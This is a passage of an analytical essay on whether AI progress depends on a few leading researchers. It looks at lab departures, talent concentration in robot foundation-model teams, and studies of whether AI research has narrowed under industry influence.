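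The statistics can easily hide optimisation work. Suppose a lab uses its chips at 60% of their theoretical speed. It buys many more, and delays from the new connections between them reduce this to 40%. Its engineers then spend months restoring it to 60%. An outside analyst sees a bigger cluster running at the usual efficiency and attributes the whole improvement to computing power. The post warns that crediting the engineers as well would count the same gain twice. But without those engineers, the enlarged cluster would have produced a third less useful output, so some of the progress that analysts attribute to chips would stop if such engineers left.

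### Can one person change the curve?

In *Smooth Exponentials for Robotics*, the robotics researcher Eric Jang (2026) argues that no individual can slow progress. Any single project can stall, and research looks uneven to the people doing it. Yet users of AI coding tools have seen steady improvement for a year, with no visible pauses for holidays or office politics. Jang compares researchers to atoms in a chemical reaction. When there are enough of them, the odd behaviour of any one averages out. In his view, a team could work all night to finish a paper, or shut its lab and protest outside OpenAI, and progress would continue because it can happen in so many other ways.

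Jang adds that smartphones and AI haven't produced visible jumps in economic growth. Income per person in the leading economies has grown by roughly 1.5–2% a year for almost 250 years, despite all the inventions of that period. Jang concedes in a footnote that key people were critical along the way, and says that their influence fades only when viewed over a long enough period.

The comparison with atoms works only if people contribute similar amounts. When a few people contribute most of the total, their good and bad years don't average out nearly as well. In the field of 1,000 researchers used above, output is so unequal that the total is as unsteady as that of 34 equal contributors. (This number is the square of the total output divided by the sum of everyone's squared outputs.) Suppose each person's output varies independently from year to year, with a standard deviation equal to its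 average. The field's output would then have a standard deviation of about 17% of its average, compared with 3% for 1,000 equal contributors.

A smooth curve also can't show how steep it would have been without certain people. If one researcher's judgement made every experiment at a lab slightly more useful for a decade, growth would be faster throughout, with no visible jump. Some of the smoothness may also come from spending on computing power. Gundlach and colleagues found that steady growth in computing power can make a single old invention look like continuous algorithmic progress, because the transformer's advantage over the LSTM keeps widening as models grow.

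Jang is probably right about most individuals, including most very good ones. Even in the unequal field above, losing the top person would slow research by only about 6%, assuming an exponent of 0.4. But Coelho asked about losing a large group chosen so that their departure would do as much damage as possible, and the effects of 266 leading researchers leaving would not cancel out.

### What happened when people left

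OpenAI has lost an unusual number of senior people, including Dario Amodei, Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, but it has stayed at the frontier. In September 2026, Jang named OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 as examples of frontier models becoming competent at robotics tasks.

This is good evidence that a rich lab can survive losing many of its leaders, but weak evidence that the losses did no harm, because we can't observe how OpenAI would have done if they had stayed. The company was also hiring and adding chips throughout, which could have hidden substantial harm. Nearly all of these people stayed in the field. Anthropic's success suggests that some of them achieved at least as much elsewhere, and their departure created another frontier lab.

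Researchers who leave their labs can slow the field even if they keep working in it. Trammell notes that in some economic models of growth, technology would advance much faster if researchers never left to start competitors. Frequent moves also break up teams, and Axios reports that research programmes depend on trust and institutional knowledge. When a team splits between rival labs, the field loses time if each half has to relearn what the other knew.

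In June 2026, Shazeer and John Jumper announced two days apart that they were leaving Google. According to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest*, Google had earlier paid more than $2 billion in a deal to hire Shazeer and part of the team at Character.AI. The effect on Google's models will take time to appear, since work on the next ones had presumably begun before the two left. Jumper's departure may also matter less to language models than his fame suggests, because he won the Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures.

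Axios also notes that one important departure can set off others, just as one or two important hires can attract more people. A lab could therefore lose several good researchers when a leader leaves, which the simple model above doesn't account for because it removes people one at a time. This would be a big loss for the lab, but a smaller one for the field if they all went to the same competitor and kept working together.

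Meta's hiring in 2025 was the same experiment in reverse. The company already had plenty of chips, and it tried to hire many leading researchers at once. Mertens and colleagues' data end in March 2025, shortly before the hiring drive, so they provide a baseline for judging what Meta got for the money. Their estimates imply that, compared with small developers, Meta got about 5 times as much out of its computing power and OpenAI got about 10 times as much.

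If the new researchers brought OpenAI's methods with them, Meta's estimate should have risen toward OpenAI's. Repeating the analysis with Meta's later models would be a fairer test than checking whether those models scored higher, because scores also rise when a company buys more chips. But the result might still be unclear, because the estimate for OpenAI is so imprecise that OpenAI may not have been ahead of Meta. Meta was also losing research scientists while it hired, so any gain from the new researchers would be mixed with the effect of those departures.

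Deaths of leading life scientists are a cleaner test than job changes, because a death removes the scientist from the field completely and rarely happens because the research is going badly. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin studied the subfields of 452 eminent academic life scientists who died prematurely. After a death, the number of papers by the scientist's collaborators in those subfields fell sharply, while papers by other researchers rose by 8.6% on average. These additional papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited.

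An 8.6% rise in outsiders' papers can make up for a large fall in collaborators' papers if outsiders write most of the papers. For example, if outsiders write 90 of every 100, they would add about 8, enough to replace more than three-quarters of the collaborators' 10. When these subfields lost a leader, other people moved in and offset part of the loss, and some of their work was very good.

Azoulay and colleagues' result challenges the assumption that a star's absence must slow a field down. But they counted papers and citations, which don't measure how fast knowledge advances, and most of the deaths removed one leader from a small subfield. Coelho asks about losing many leaders from the same field at once, including people who would otherwise have replaced one another.

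Frontier language-model research would also be much harder for newcomers to enter than biology. A biologist who wants to work in a dead scientist's subfield can read the published papers and apply for a grant. Someone replacing a departed pretraining lead would need methods that the lab never published and a training run that might cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Most replacements would therefore have to come from inside the frontier labs, where the resignations would have left fewer experienced people to train them.

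## Is robotics driven by as few people?

No one seems to have published a direct comparison of how many people drive robotics and how many drive language models. *AI Is Running Circles Around Robotics*, an article about why robots lag behind other AI, comes closest. It says that fewer people work on robotics than on AI, but it gives no numbers, and a small field does not necessarily depend on a few top researchers. The comparison therefore has to rest on what anyone can observe, such as who wrote the main papers, where they worked before, and what it costs a newcomer to join.

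It also makes sense only for the part of robotics that resembles language-model research. In The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren't advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), the Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg explained that most roboticists still rely on physics, mathematics and hand-built models of the environment, while a newer camp expects large amounts of data to be enough. The newer camp builds robot foundation models, which are trained to control many kinds of robot across many tasks.

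### How a language model comes to control a robot

Most robot foundation models start as vision-language models, which take in images and text and write text. In *RT-2*, Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) turned two of Google's models into robot controllers by representing movements as text. At each step the model writes eight whole numbers: one is a stop signal, six set how far the robot's hand moves and turns, and one sets how far the gripper opens. The team trained the model on robot demonstrations and ordinary web data together. The demonstrations never showed a robot placing things on a particular number or icon, but RT-2 could do it because it had learned from the web what those symbols were.

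*π0* (2024), from the start-up Physical Intelligence, keeps the vision-language model and adds an "action expert", a smaller network that produces continuous movements instead of rounded numbers. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version with about 5 billion parameters, 4 billion of them in a part that began as Gemma 3, one of Google's open-weight models. A second model, adapted from an open image generator, generates an image of how the scene should look after the next step. The team labelled its training episodes with their speed, quality and mistakes, so the model could learn from bad attempts without copying them. π0.7 controlled a robot for which it had no laundry training data and folded T-shirts about as well as expert human operators did on their first attempts at controlling that robot.

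So robotics teams get much of their models' general knowledge from other people's pretraining, but they don't need the best pretrained models. The Substack writer ameliakmichael argues that once a model can understand a command and recognise the objects on a table, a better one adds little, so new frontier models rarely lead directly to better robot models. If that is right, robotics has so far depended much less than chatbot development on the few people who can lead a frontier pretraining run.

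### Who is on the papers

| Work | Year | Names | Where the authors worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-2 | 2023 | 54 | Google DeepMind |
| Open X-Embodiment | 2023 | 292 | 46 institutions and companies |
| π0 | 2024 | 24 | Physical Intelligence |
| GR00T N1 | 2025 | At least 33 | Mostly Nvidia |
| π0.7 | 2026 | 87 | Physical Intelligence |

Judged by author counts, a crude measure, a leading robotics team is about as big as many language-model teams. The π0.7 paper lists 87 names, compared with 80 on DeepMind's Gopher paper and at least 94 researchers and engineers behind DeepSeek-V3.2. The core group may be much smaller, since Brohan and colleagues credit only 27 of their paper's 54 authors with training and evaluating the models.

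Robotics papers also leave out most of the people who made the underlying language model. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) describes models that Google built on Gemini 2.0, and Google's report on the next version, Gemini 2.5, lists 3,295 names. Counting the language model's contributors means that a robot model takes more people than a language model, but excluding them ignores where the robot model gets its common sense.

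*Open X-Embodiment* (O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues, 2023) pooled 60 datasets from 34 labs, covering 22 kinds of robot, and made the result freely available. Frontier language models have nothing like it. Even so, about 130 of the paper's 292 authors, including Goldberg, were at Google DeepMind, Berkeley or Stanford.

Many more groups now build these models. *From Foundation to Application* (2026) cites at least six series with new versions in 2026: Xiaomi-Robotics, ABot, Galaxea, RLDX, HoloBrain and Being-H. *StellaVLA* (2026) cites another from Alibaba's Qwen team, and *ScaleVLA* (2026) cites GR00T 2, the successor to Nvidia's earlier models. The field looks broad, but a list of teams can't show who had the ideas. Some of the newer groups may be following recipes that Google and Physical Intelligence published first.

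### How much goes back to Google, Berkeley and Stanford

Physical Intelligence is the clearest example of a team that grew out of one earlier group. Eight of π0's 24 authors had also co-authored RT-2, including company co-founders Karol Hausman and Sergey Levine. Levine, who is also a Berkeley professor, told Patel in *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think* that many of the company's staff had come from Google and that its work built on Google's.

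The company has since hired widely. π0.7 also has eight authors from RT-2, but they are only 9% of its 87 authors. Twelve of the 87 appear in Open X-Embodiment, ten of them at Google DeepMind, Berkeley or Stanford and two at the Toyota Research Institute. The early team has stayed together unusually well by the standards of language-model labs, with 21 of π0's 24 authors also on π0.7 a year and a half later.

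Other start-ups have similar roots. Pete Florence, an author of RT-2, co-founded Generalist. Open X-Embodiment lists Tony Zhao and Cheng Chi, who founded Sunday Robotics, with Stanford affiliations. Eric Jang, whose argument that no individual can bend the curve came up earlier, was an author of a 2022 Google paper on language models and robots, as were Levine and Hausman.

But Skild AI's founders, Deepak Pathak and Abhinav Gupta, came from Carnegie Mellon. Nvidia's GR00T N1 shares at least four authors with Open X-Embodiment who, at the time of the earlier paper, were at Nvidia or at universities other than Berkeley and Stanford. A few groups therefore trained a large share of the American leaders in robotics, but those leaders don't all share one academic lineage, and the lineage of the Chinese companies' leaders would have to be traced separately.

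The researchers' shared origin is also weak evidence that their talent is rare. Collecting the robot data for RT-2 took 13 robots 17 months in an office kitchen. Few employers would pay for that at the time, so people who wanted to do this kind of work went to the ones that would. As with language models, some of the concentration exists because few places offered the opportunity to do the work.

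### What makes leaders scarce, and what doesn't

Scarce data favours a few leaders, at least while companies don't share it. Karl Pertsch, who helped organise Open X-Embodiment, says in IBM's *The data gap that’s holding back robotics* that the largest datasets in robotics research held only a few tens of hours around 2023. Open X-Embodiment's pooled collection had about 2,000. Xiaomi had trained a model on more than 100,000 hours by July 2026, according to the references in *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (2026). A university can't easily match that. The roboticist Rodney Brooks writes that the cost of cloud computing has priced academics out of generative AI, and that the cost of people has priced them out of humanoid robotics.

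Physical experiments are slow, so a robotics team can run only a few, which also makes research taste more valuable, just as a shortage of chips does. Brohan and colleagues ran about 6,000 evaluation trials, each on a real robot, whereas a language model can answer thousands of test questions in minutes. The effect of slow experiments is weaker than it sounds, because many small labs can afford a robot arm, though none can afford a $200 million pretraining run.

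The variety of hardware, however, spreads useful know-how across many companies. O'Neill and colleagues warn that the same command can produce very different motions on different robots, so somebody has to know the quirks of each machine. That know-how will matter less if models keep getting better at moving between robots, as π0.7 did with the T-shirts.

Smaller training budgets should also favour many leaders, since more teams can let someone run a project from start to finish. The largest K2-Horizon model has about 75 times as many parameters as π0.7. Parekh (2026), in *Physical AI w/ Nvidia's Long Game in Robots, Cars & More*, puts Nvidia's annual sales for robots, cars and drones at about $10 billion out of roughly $303 billion, or 3%. That share is only a rough guide to relative computing budgets, and the gap may be closing for the largest robot models. *ScaleVLA* describes a robot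 model with 552 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as π0.7.

The lack of a common benchmark has mixed effects. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) cites several rival tests, and a robotics panel at Stanford concluded that evaluation was becoming one of the biggest obstacles to deploying robots. Without an agreed test, weak approaches survive longer and more teams can plausibly claim to lead. But investors and job applicants also have to rely on reputation, which favours people who are already famous. The spread of credible teams is probably the larger effect in research, and the advantage to famous people the larger one in funding. Six start-ups took more than 35% of all venture investment in robotics in 2024, according to the business publication Colossus.

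China's many hardware companies broaden the field. Jang reports that strong Chinese companies are pursuing every combination of robot body, data source, model design and market, and that cheap parts and open-weight models let new companies start further ahead. In Sequoia Capital's *Building the “App Store” for Robots*, Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face describes a huge community forming around the company's open robotics software, in a field he had thought was tiny. But people who make good robot arms can't necessarily improve a foundation model, so the hardware companies add more participants than likely leaders.

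Robotics jobs in the United States are less open. *Robotics Needs Fewer Roboticists*, an essay from the venture capital firm a16z, complains that a few large humanoid companies hire much of the talent and that many employers require a graduate degree for working on robots. Its author was surprised by how quickly interns with only bachelor's-level training became useful. If that experience is typical, some of the apparent shortage of talent comes from hiring habits.

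### Is the field ready to scale?

Jang's September 2026 essay is the best argument that robotics no longer depends on a few groups. Jang once thought home robots would need millions of hours of data from people remotely operating robots in customers' homes, but now thinks a model can learn most of what it needs from other sources, with a small amount of data from the target robot at the end. The typical data mix in 2026 is a few million hours of video from cameras that people wear, a few hundred thousand hours from handheld grippers, tens of thousands of hours from remotely operated robots, and a few hours of polished demonstrations on the target robot.

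Since most of this isn't tied to particular hardware, Jang expects the same kind of data to help every lab. Researchers without a robot could then measure how performance improves with more data. The frontier models that Jang considers competent at robot tasks are the same ones the public uses, so outsiders can test that competence themselves.

However, companies can use the same standard mix of data without sharing a dataset. Jang says that the exact composition varies between companies, and a company that has paid for a million hours of video has little reason to give it to rivals. Levine said on The Peterman Pod (*Sergey Levine*) that robotics has never really embraced data sharing, and that changing this would take more than one company.

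Levine also places the field at an earlier stage than Jang does. In the same 2026 interview, Levine said that robotics was still establishing its basic technologies, and that nobody should expect models to improve on a predictable curve as they get bigger. Levine compared this stage to the period before the transformer. Levine had told Patel in September 2025 that robotics probably didn't need profoundly new ideas but did need "the right synthesis" of known ones, which can be just as hard to find.

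This disagreement bears on how few people could drive progress in robotics. If the field is still looking for its equivalent of the transformer, a team of eight could yet do for robotics what the transformer's inventors did for language. If Jang is right that the main ingredients are in place, most of the remaining progress will come from the large number of people now adding data, hardware and improvements. Levine's view is close to Jang's, since he thinks the pieces are nearly in place. He has also started to stress the less glamorous work of collecting the right data from real use, which a few brilliant researchers can't do by themselves (Heater, 2026, *Sergey Levine on Why Real-World Data Will Define Physical AI*).

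Goldberg doubts that the data is close to enough. By Goldberg's calculation, a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train language models, and robots probably need more data because their task is harder. 100,000 years of nonstop reading is 876 million hours. Jang's few million hours of video would be between 0.1% and 1% of that, and the tens of thousands of hours from real robots would be about 0.01% at most.

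An hour of reading and an hour of video aren't really comparable, though. Levine preferred to compare Physical Intelligence's data with the datasets used to train models on images and text, and estimated in 2025 that it was 10 to 100 times smaller. Goldberg's stronger objection is that video doesn't record the exact motions a robot would have to make. Jang answers that the small amount of robot data at the end can supply those. π0.7's success with unfamiliar robots and kitchen appliances partly supports Jang, but it doesn't show that the method will become as reliable as people would want at home.

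### Does robotics lag because fewer people work on it?

*AI Is Running Circles Around Robotics* suggests that robotics is behind partly because it has fewer good people and weaker funding. In a discussion of the article among roboticists, one participant argued that the cost of hardware is a more basic cause. Anyone with a $2,000 laptop can do useful work on language, while experiments with a walking robot start at around $100,000, so fewer people do them. If that is right, the small workforce is partly a result of hardware costs and should not be counted as a separate cause.

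Roboticists have also tried adding people. In Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*, Hausman recalls that the field long believed enough engineers, thinking hard enough, could write code for anything a robot might meet. They tried for years and found the world too complicated. Hausman argues that the limit was software rather than hardware, because more than a decade ago robots could already clean a whole house when a person operated them remotely. That example is strong evidence for tidying up but weaker for delicate work with the hands, which Goldberg considers the main obstacle. Hausman also has a commercial interest in the argument, since his company sells the software.

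Recent investment provides a rough test of whether robotics lacks only money and staff. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Investors have put nearly $12 billion into humanoid robots this year*, reports that the total is more than double the record set in 2025, and that robot makers still say they lack data. In August 2026, The Information's *Robots Are in Their GPT-2 Era* described roboticists as well funded while their robots struggled to untangle cables and chop vegetables. If only money and staff were missing, the new funding should have brought some visible progress by now, though teams hired this year have had little time to produce anything. Lichtenberg's main source is also a company that sells robot data.

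More people would help produce data. Goldberg notes that eight hours of remotely operating a robot yields only eight hours of data. At 2,000 hours a year each, about 438,000 operators would need a year to record Goldberg's 100,000 years of data. The labour shortage is in operators and technicians, and adding a hundred elite researchers would do little about it unless they found a way to need less data. Small research teams may be a sensible response to this. Sacra's *Physical AI Data and Tooling*, which relies on an interview, describes teams of five or six people who work on robot manipulation inside well-funded companies and are limited mainly by data and tools.

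### What happens as the frontier labs move in

Language-model companies are entering robotics quickly. Google announced Gemini 4 Hydrogen, a faster model for general-purpose robotics, on 17 November 2026. In *OpenAI Offers Robotics Engineers Base Salaries Up to $500K*, Cross (2026) counted 27 open robotics jobs at OpenAI in September, up from 11 in May. OpenAI closed its previous robotics programme in 2021. The best-paid of the new jobs involves building systems to handle training data. The division's head, Aditya Ramesh, is best known for the image generator DALL-E. *Robotics & physical AI*, on the news site AIAIAI.FYI, relays a Financial Times report that DeepSeek and Moonshot are also making robot "brains".

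Individual researchers are also moving into robotics. Seattle DJC's *Top developers are pivoting from chatbots to physical AI* (2026) opens with Louis Castricato, who felt close to a dead end after nearly eight years studying language models. People like Castricato and Ramesh make robotics less dependent on the old Google robotics group, but may make it more dependent on the people who already lead in language models.

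How few people drive robotics depends largely on whether general models replace specialised ones. If each new frontier model could control robots a little better without any robot-specific training, the people who choose its data and lead its pretraining would also determine much of the progress in robotics. ameliakmichael describes another route to the same result, in which a frontier model builds simulations realistic enough to train robots, or works out from existing videos how people moved. Either would avoid the slow collection of robot data and remove some of the advantage of companies that have spent years on it.

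If robots still need large amounts of their own data, the advantage may go to whoever has the most robots in use. Levine accepts that a company could pull ahead this way, as its robots collect data that makes them better and so easier to sell. But a million recordings of a robot welding cars would mostly produce a better welder, so a company needs variety as well as volume. This kind of lead would belong to an organisation with thousands of machines and customers, and a departing researcher would find it difficult to take along.

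Open-weight models would let everyone else contribute in both cases. In late 2026, Multiverse Computing shrank Physical Intelligence's π0.5 by 60%. The smaller model ran on a small computer with 8 gigabytes of memory and scored 30.8% on one public benchmark, up from 20.5% for the original. The most likely outcome is probably that a few people will shape the base models and many more will adapt them to particular robots and jobs.

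In April 2026, Jang told a small audience that the first two or three general-purpose home robots would go on sale in October 2027, and that a dozen or more companies in China and the United States would quickly follow. If they do, the first teams will have led by months, which would help to show how much a lead is worth.

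## Does reliance on a small group narrow what the field explores?

Most language-model companies have settled on pretraining a transformer and then improving it with reinforcement learning, while robotics companies are still pursuing different machines and kinds of data. Some prominent researchers think the language-model field settled too early.

If a small group gets impressive results with one approach, the field could neglect others. Investors would fund more companies to do the same thing, and students would choose it because it leads to jobs. Researchers would judge every new idea on benchmarks, the standard tests on which the winning approach already does well, so a young alternative would look like a failure. The people who could have developed it would leave, and its lack of progress would seem to confirm that it doesn't work.

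Only the first step depends on the group being small. Investors, students and benchmark designers could follow a success by 10,000 people just as easily. Evidence that research has narrowed therefore doesn't by itself show that reliance on a few people was the cause.

### Has research become narrower?

Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, analysed 7,180,635 English-language computer-science papers from 1990 to 2025. For each paper, they took the ten keywords that best distinguished its abstract from others. For each year, they counted how many papers had each keyword and calculated the Gini coefficient of those counts, a measure economists use for income inequality. The coefficient is 0 if every keyword appears in equally many papers, and close to 1 if a few keywords account for nearly all the appearances.

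The coefficient stayed near 0.26 for decades, then rose to 0.33 between 2017 and 2025. Citations also became more unequal, as their coefficient rose from 0.60 to 0.69 before falling slightly. AI's share of computer-science papers grew from 40% to more than 55%.

A rise of 0.07 is large for a measure that had hardly moved since 1990, but attention is still far from concentrated on a few keywords. Some of the rise may come from the growing number of papers. In a bigger collection, popular keywords get larger counts while new rare ones keep appearing once or twice, which can raise the coefficient even if researchers' interests haven't changed. Lu and colleagues found the same pattern with 5 or 15 keywords per paper, but drawing an equal number of papers from each year would be a better check.

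They also labelled each author's main field (AI, systems or theory) in every year the author published, and found 918,862 changes of field, 53.81% of them into AI. That percentage alone doesn't show a large shift toward AI, because someone who switches back and forth between AI and systems makes half of those moves into AI. The net flow is more informative. Arrivals in AI exceeded departures by at least 70,000 over the 36 years.

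Lu and colleagues describe the typical switcher as mid-career and say switching peaks at "age 31.8", but they count age from a researcher's first paper, so someone who first published at 25 would be about 57 at the peak. The people most likely to switch are therefore well established, and students who start out in AI don't count as switchers.

The study's 73,089 peer reviews cover 26,731 submissions to 45 conferences and workshops. Between 2017 and 2025, reviewers' average confidence in their own judgements fell from 3.9 to 2.9 on a scale from 0 to 5. Lu and colleagues suspect that many reviewers are now newcomers and that organisers struggle to match papers with experts. If so, reviewers may often fail to recognise a good unfamiliar idea. But part of the drop may come from comparing different events, because only ICLR appears in all nine years of the data and most of the others appear only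 from 2023 onwards.

Lu and colleagues' boldest claim is that each breakthrough uses up the variety of ideas that the next one will need. They treat a noun as an idea if at least ten papers use it in each of two consecutive years, and count it as dead after three years below that level. New ideas surged after AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition model that began the deep-learning boom, and again after the transformer, but declined each time. The total number of living ideas followed an S-shaped growth curve and then dropped below it, modestly after AlexNet and severely after the transformer. Another drop seems to have begun since language models took off in 2022, though they say it is too soon to be sure.

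This evidence is weaker than the seven million papers behind it suggest. Scientists can describe a new method in old words, or use a fashionable noun without having a new idea. The fitted curve also has six parameters, while the cycle from 2012 to 2017 contains at most six yearly counts, so a close fit there proves little.

The study also can't show that the transformer caused the narrowing. *Study of 7.2 million papers* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that computing capacity, investment and commercial demand were all growing at the same time. The timing is also odd, because the transformer paper, published in mid-2017 and mainly about translation, could hardly have redirected all of computer science that year. Lu and colleagues smooth their charts with three-year averages, which could hide a later break or a slower change that had already begun.

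Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, did find an earlier start to the narrowing. They measured how little vocabulary two randomly chosen papers share. Computer-science papers grew more alike at an almost steady rate from 2015, slowing slightly since 2021, while physics and mathematics papers hardly changed. In biomedicine, an apparent loss of variety came mostly from standard passages about licences and authors' roles. Computer-science papers have also become more uniform in format, but they didn't correct for this as they did in biomedicine, so their figures may overstate the change in topics.

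Both studies cover all of computer science, which can narrow simply because AI takes up more of it. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, examined AI research alone, up to August 2020. They used software to sort papers into hundreds of topics, then measured how evenly the papers were spread across them and how different the topics were. On most measures, variety rose strongly after 2012 and levelled off from 2017. The pattern was broadly similar when they sampled 1,000 papers from each year.

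Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, analyze 80,814 papers from five leading AI conferences through 2025. Papers with "language model" among their keywords rose from 944 in 2023 to 3,720 in 2025, or from 8% to 19% of the total. But the conferences grew so fast that the number of papers without that keyword also rose, by 44%, from 11,177 to 16,080. Some of those papers surely use language models under another name. Even so, an alternative to language models can keep as many researchers as before while its share of the field falls sharply.

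### How companies came to set the agenda

Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson documented industry's growing influence in a 2023 paper in *Science*. Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry* gives the main figures. Companies hired nearly 70% of new AI PhDs in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. They built 96% of the largest models in 2021, up from 11% in 2010, and their image-recognition models were on average 29 times as large as academic ones. Across 20 benchmarks, companies, alone or with a university, had the leading model 90% of the time in 2022, up from 26% in 2013.

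Benchmarks let companies steer researchers they don't employ. In *Study*, Ahmed told Eastwood that if industry's tests become the standard, postdoctoral researchers are more likely to follow industry's lead than to think differently.

Companies now build nearly all notable models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 87 from companies in 2025 and one from a university, plus a few joint or other projects. Developers kept the training code private for 80 of that year's 95 notable models, which makes it harder for outsiders to try variations.

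The movement of people is less one-sided. The number of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada grew by 22% between 2022 and 2024, and Stanford HAI reports that all of the growth went to universities. Industry's share fell from 77% to about 63%, according to Wally Boston's *AI in Academia*. By these figures, companies hired almost the same number in both years: for every 100 new PhDs in 2022 there were 122 in 2024, and companies hired about 77 each time.

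Counts of new graduates don't include the senior people who leave, though. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, Chandar and Frazier (2026) describe friends and colleagues leaving prestigious universities, including Stanford and the University of Texas, where they themselves work, for what they call the "Silicon Tower". People inside the labs work with models months ahead of the public ones, so a professor who stays at a university can study only what the labs had months earlier.

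Some of these people may come back. Jewish World Review's *AI poaching* names four academics at AI companies, all on leave from their universities. The older counts of departures are also small. Linux Foundation's *From Campus to Community Part Two* cites a count of 211 AI professors who left North American universities between 2004 and 2018, about 14 a year, though each would have trained many students.

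Researchers who move permanently to industry write 65% fewer papers a year afterwards, according to *Attention and Money Is All You Need*. They file more than six times as many patents, and their pay rises by 63% relative to similar people who changed jobs within academia. The drop in papers is a problem for every study that measures variety by counting papers, because someone who stops publishing may have given up an unusual idea or may be pursuing it privately with far more chips.

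Companies' published research looks narrower than everyone else's. In equal-sized samples of papers from after 2015, Klinger and colleagues found less variety in company work on every measure. Companies concentrated on deep learning, advertising, recommendation systems and hardware, and did less work on health and ethics. But when Klinger and colleagues compared individual organisations and adjusted for how much each published, the gap was statistically clear on only two of nine measures in their simplest model. MIT, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and Stanford were among the narrowest organisations, along with Google and Microsoft, although the estimates for individual organisations were very imprecise.

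### What the critics are building instead

Llion Jones is one of the transformer's eight inventors and now chief technology officer of the research company Sakana AI. According to VentureBeat's *Sakana AI's CTO says he's absolutely sick of transformers*, he told a conference in October 2025 that all the interest, money and talent in AI had narrowed its research, and he blamed pressure from investors. In a podcast that VoiceRank summarises, he argues that transformers work so well that everyone concentrates on small changes to them. Sakana has proposed an alternative, the Continuous Thought Machine, in which the timing of artificial neurons' activity carries information.

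In an interview with MUFG, a Japanese bank, Jones said there was still "enormous value" to extract from transformers, but that too few researchers were working on AI's remaining problems.

Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that Yann LeCun considers large language models a dead end and left Meta to build "world models", which learn to predict how an environment will change. His preferred method predicts an abstract summary of what comes next instead of every pixel or word. His start-up, AMI Labs, has $1.03 billion to try this, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). Research from his circle in May 2026 supported the method but showed that current models were brittle.

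Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, objects instead that language models mostly imitate people, and argues that AI should learn continually from its own experience. His earlier essay, *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), had argued that general methods that exploit growing computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge, and many language-model researchers took it as support for making models bigger. Sutton and David Silver set out the programme of learning from experience in a 2025 essay, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. Frontier labs have moved partway toward this with reinforcement learning, but they still begin with human text.

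All three critics belong to the small group of famous researchers that the field supposedly relies on too much. An unknown researcher with LeCun's plan would probably not have raised a billion dollars. Reliance on a few people can widen what the field explores when one of them disagrees with the rest, but it also means an alternative may get no funding if no famous researcher backs it. Even AMI's funding is modest by its rivals' standards, since Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about five times as much on computing power for research and development in 2024.

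### The case for concentrating on what works

Lu and colleagues accept that convergence can be efficient, and object mainly to the alternatives it neglects. When most researchers use the same design, one group's improvement usually works in everyone else's models, and engineers need to write fast software for only one kind of network. Outsiders benefit too. Eastwood notes that Meta and Google developed PyTorch and TensorFlow, the free software that much of academic AI research now uses.

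Even if language models prove to be a dead end, concentrating on them has produced substantial progress since 2025. Jones points to major advances in coding agents, which write and test software with little supervision. Chandar and Frazier report that AI agents at OpenAI do the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for every day of human labour. Robotics has benefited too, because most robot foundation models start from a vision-language model.

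There is also plenty of variety within the approach, and some outside it is growing. Khanbayov and Kurban looked for publication patterns that tend to come before a topic takes off. They found them in several topics that might therefore grow, including reasoning, agents and LeCun's favoured alternative, world models. The patterns are a weak guide, since in an earlier test 27% of the topics they flagged took off, compared with 13.5% of topics in general.

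The best argument for protecting alternatives comes from the history of deep learning. Researchers introduced many of its key ideas in the 1950s and 1980s but couldn't use them at scale until the 2010s, when suitable data, software and chips (originally for video games) became available. Klinger and colleagues cite Sara Hooker's term for this, a "hardware lottery", in which an idea wins partly because it suits the available machines. If everyone had abandoned neural networks before then, someone would have had to rediscover them. But deep learning survived as a minority interest, which suggests that an alternative needs only a small share of the field, as long as some capable people keep working on it.

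Losing a few dozen teams can still greatly reduce the chance of a breakthrough in an alternative to transformers. Suppose each team working on the alternative has a 1% chance of a breakthrough in the next decade, independently of the others. With 50 teams, the chance that at least one succeeds is 39%. With 10 teams, it is under 10%. If the 40 teams that left joined 1,000 already working on transformers, they would increase that effort by only 4%.

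A funder who cared about the whole field might therefore pay those teams to stay. No single company has much reason to, because its competitors would share the benefit. Klinger and colleagues describe an economic model by Daron Acemoglu with a similar result: researchers have strong incentives to work on the dominant technology even when society would be better off if some didn't. Schneier on Security's *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* argues that universities should support researchers at every level rather than compete to hire stars. That advice fits the example, since the money needed to hire one star could fund many obscure teams.

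### Few people, costly chips or shared incentives?

The same narrowing could come from the tastes of a few leaders, the cost of computing, or incentives that push everyone in the same direction.

Leaders have the most direct influence over a lab's few big training runs, so an idea they dislike may never be tested at full scale. They have this power because computing is expensive. If a frontier run cost $20,000, someone else would try the idea, and one leader's bad judgement would hardly matter.

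A few people could also narrow a field through peer review. Some conferences now ask people who submit more papers to do more reviewing, and Lu and colleagues simulated the effects of this rule. Five of their 100 simulated scientists submitted about ten times as many papers as the others. Under the strongest version of the rule, these five were also about ten times as likely to get reviewing work, other things being equal, and the accepted papers clustered around their tastes. However, the simulated reviewers gave much more weight to taste than to quality. The model shows that a few prolific people could narrow a field this way without intending to, but Lu and colleagues present it only as an illustration.

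Azoulay and colleagues' study of star life scientists who died early is better evidence that leaders can hold a field back. Some of the outsiders who published more after a star's death may have had good ideas that they couldn't or wouldn't pursue while the star was alive.

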